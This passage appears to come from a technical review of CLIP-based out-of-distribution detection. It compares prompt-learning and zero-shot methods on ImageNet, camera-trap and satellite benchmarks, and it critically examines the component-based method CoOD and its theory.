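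The averages support this only weakly. The five zero-shot methods lose 5.3 points on average, and the four few-shot methods lose 5.9. The zero-shot method CLIPN-A has the largest single drop, 7.27 points, and ID-like prompts, a few-shot method, lose less than the zero-shot average.

Comparing methods that use the same score is more informative. From ImageNet-X to ImageNet-FS-X, CoOp loses 7.22 points and zero-shot MCM loses 5.49, while LoCoOp loses 5.34 and zero-shot GL-MCM loses 4.57. With the same score, prompt learning therefore adds 0.8 to 1.7 points to the loss. This removes most of CoOp's advantage over MCM, which shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.6.

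The methods rank in nearly the same order on both tests (rank correlation 0.90), so a user who expects closely related OOD classes could choose a method by its ImageNet-X results, even if image quality will vary. The choice of OOD classes affects the ranking much more than the image conditions do.

### Camera traps and satellite images

On iWildCam, the collection of camera-trap photographs, higher classification accuracy comes with worse out-of-distribution detection. CoOp raises accuracy at the familiar camera locations from 7.63% to 40.79%, but AUROC falls from 76.42% for zero-shot MCM to 71.35%. LoCoOp has the highest accuracy, 45.43%, but its AUROC is seven points below that of zero-shot GL-MCM. NegPrompt is the best method on ImageNet-X but the worst on iWildCam, and the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.43.

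The model correctly names only one known animal in thirteen, so its AUROC of 76% for detecting OOD images is surprising. Empty frames may explain part of this, because iWildCam's OOD images include a class for pictures with no animal. A photograph of bare vegetation probably fits no animal name much better than the others, so MCM can give it a low score even if the model can't tell species apart.

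Training could make empty camera-trap frames harder to reject. The cameras stay in one place, so a species may appear repeatedly in front of the same few backgrounds. If CoOp's class text embeddings move towards those backgrounds, an empty frame from the same camera will score higher.

Suppose that half of the OOD images were empty, and that the AUROC for unfamiliar animals was 55% both before and after training. The AUROC for empty frames would then have to have fallen from about 98% to 88%. The average would have dropped even though detection of new species had not changed.

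Noda and colleagues instead suggest that training makes subtle differences between species harder to detect. They do not report how many frames are empty, so their results do not show which explanation is right. LoCoOp's result is some evidence against the empty-frame explanation, since LoCoOp trains the model to reject background patches and still loses more than CoOp. But it selects those patches using CLIP's class rankings, which must be unreliable when zero-shot accuracy is below 8%. Separate AUROC values for empty frames and unfamiliar animals would settle the question.

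FMoW, the satellite collection, has no empty class, and prompt learning slightly improves detection there. CoOp raises accuracy from 20.14% to 37.97% and AUROC from 52.80% to 56.44%. This fits the explanation based on empty frames, though the two collections differ in many other ways. None of the methods would be much use on FMoW, since even CoOp ranks the ID image above the OOD image in only about 56 of 100 pairs.

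CoOp's accuracy is 41.44% at new camera locations and 39.53% on satellite images from other years, both slightly higher than under familiar conditions. The change of camera or year therefore does not seem to be the reason these collections are hard. The AUROC figures combine familiar and changed conditions, so they do not show whether the changed conditions make detection worse.

Noda and colleagues tested no model in which one or both encoders were fully fine-tuned. This gap is important because CLIP's pretraining prepares it so poorly for camera-trap photographs that a frozen image encoder may be the main limit. Goyal and colleagues have already fine-tuned both encoders on iWildCam for classification. Training the same way on only the 91 ID animals and then applying MCM, NegLabel and energy would show whether the advantage of a trained image encoder extends to field data.

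### Looking at the parts of an object

Another way to use more visual detail is to keep CLIP frozen and look at an object part by part. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that one embedding of the whole image smooths over small differences, while single patches are too noisy. Their method, CoOD, works with parts such as a handle or a beak:

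1. ChatGPT-4o lists the visible parts of each ID class, usually four to six. A bucket has a body, handle, rim and base.
2. Heat maps from CLIP locate the object and its parts. CoOD zooms in on the object and, for each part, blurs everything else.
3. CLIP compares each part with the text for that part. This gives the component shift score.
4. CoOD matches the positions of the parts to those in stored ID photographs. This gives the compositional consistency score, which is low if, say, a cup's handle is in the wrong place.

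The component shift score multiplies the probability of a class by the average probability of its parts:

$$\text{CSS}(x)=\max_y\; p(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{q=1}^{n_y}p(q\mid x_{yq})$$

where $n_y$ is the number of parts of class $y$ and $x_{yq}$ is the image with everything but part $q$ blurred. The final score adds the compositional score with a weight, typically 0.2 for fine-grained tests and 0.5 for others. Training plays no role, but the stored photographs are 1% of the training set. On ImageNet-1k that is about 12,800 images, not far short of the 16,000 that prompt learning usually uses.

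Liu and colleagues also tested a fast version, CoOD-F, which compares the part names with the ordinary embedding of the whole image and skips the last step. The table gives AUROC for CLIP-B/16 without learned prompts.

| Test | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, about half of each group ID | 75.4% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| NINCO | 73.6% | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 78.3% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
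| ImageNet classes with similar parts | 68.8% | 64.6% | 75.4% |
| ID classes in unusual styles | 66.3% | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | 54.5% | 81.1% | 94.2% |

The gain on birds is by far the largest for real photographs, with FPR95 falling from 73.0% to 22.7%. The source of the gain is less clear. CoOD-F never isolates a part, yet it already achieves more than four fifths of the improvement in AUROC. The lists of parts also don't distinguish related species. In the ImageNet list, for example, goldfinch, house finch and junco all have a beak, head, wings and tail.

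The theory behind the method does not explain it well. Liu and colleagues treat each part as an independent piece of evidence, which the detector finds with probability $\psi_{\text{in}}$ in ID images and $\psi_{\text{out}}$ in OOD images. With $n$ parts and a normal approximation,

$$\text{FPR95}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\psi_{\text{in}}(1-\psi_{\text{in}})}-\sqrt{n}\,(\psi_{\text{in}}-\psi_{\text{out}})}{\sqrt{\psi_{\text{out}}(1-\psi_{\text{out}})}}\right)$$

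where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, going from four parts to 16 would lower FPR95 from about 41% to 7%, so the benefit should build up as parts are added. In the experiment on birds, a single part lowered FPR95 from 73.0% to 18.7%. Four parts lowered it only to 15.8%, and with 12 it rose to 21.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to parts too small for the encoder to represent well, but they don't show why one part does nearly all the work. A result this large needs an independent replication.

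The gains on the ImageNet-based sets are smaller and more credible. ImageNet-OOD keeps differences in image collection small, and CoOD lowers FPR95 there from 81.0% to 51.4%. In the test with unusual styles, the ID images include drawings and other renditions, while the OOD images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a detector that reacts to style will mistake ID images for OOD ones and vice versa. CoOD beats MCM by 13 points on this test.

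The test with generated objects measures something else. Many users would still want a cup with its handle on the inside to be labeled "cup". If OOD means belonging to none of the task's classes, it is not clear that a detector should reject this cup.

CoOD's results on NINCO can be compared with those of the fine-tuned models because the zero-shot MCM baselines of Liu and colleagues and of Kim and Hwang are within a point of each other. CoOD's AUROC of 80.0% is higher than the 77.1% for zero-shot NegLabel, but lower than the 84.2% for 16-shot CoOp with NegLabel and the 87.2% for both CMA and full fine-tuning. Adding learned CoOp prompts to CoOD lowers its FPR95 from 65.8% to 52.2%, close to CMA's 49.7%, but raises its AUROC only to 80.6%.

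CoOD is also slow. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it processed about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM. The fast version runs at 85 images per second but barely beats MCM on NINCO. Liu and colleagues tested CoOD with pretrained and prompt-tuned models but not with a fully fine-tuned encoder, which may already have learned many of the details that the parts are meant to supply.
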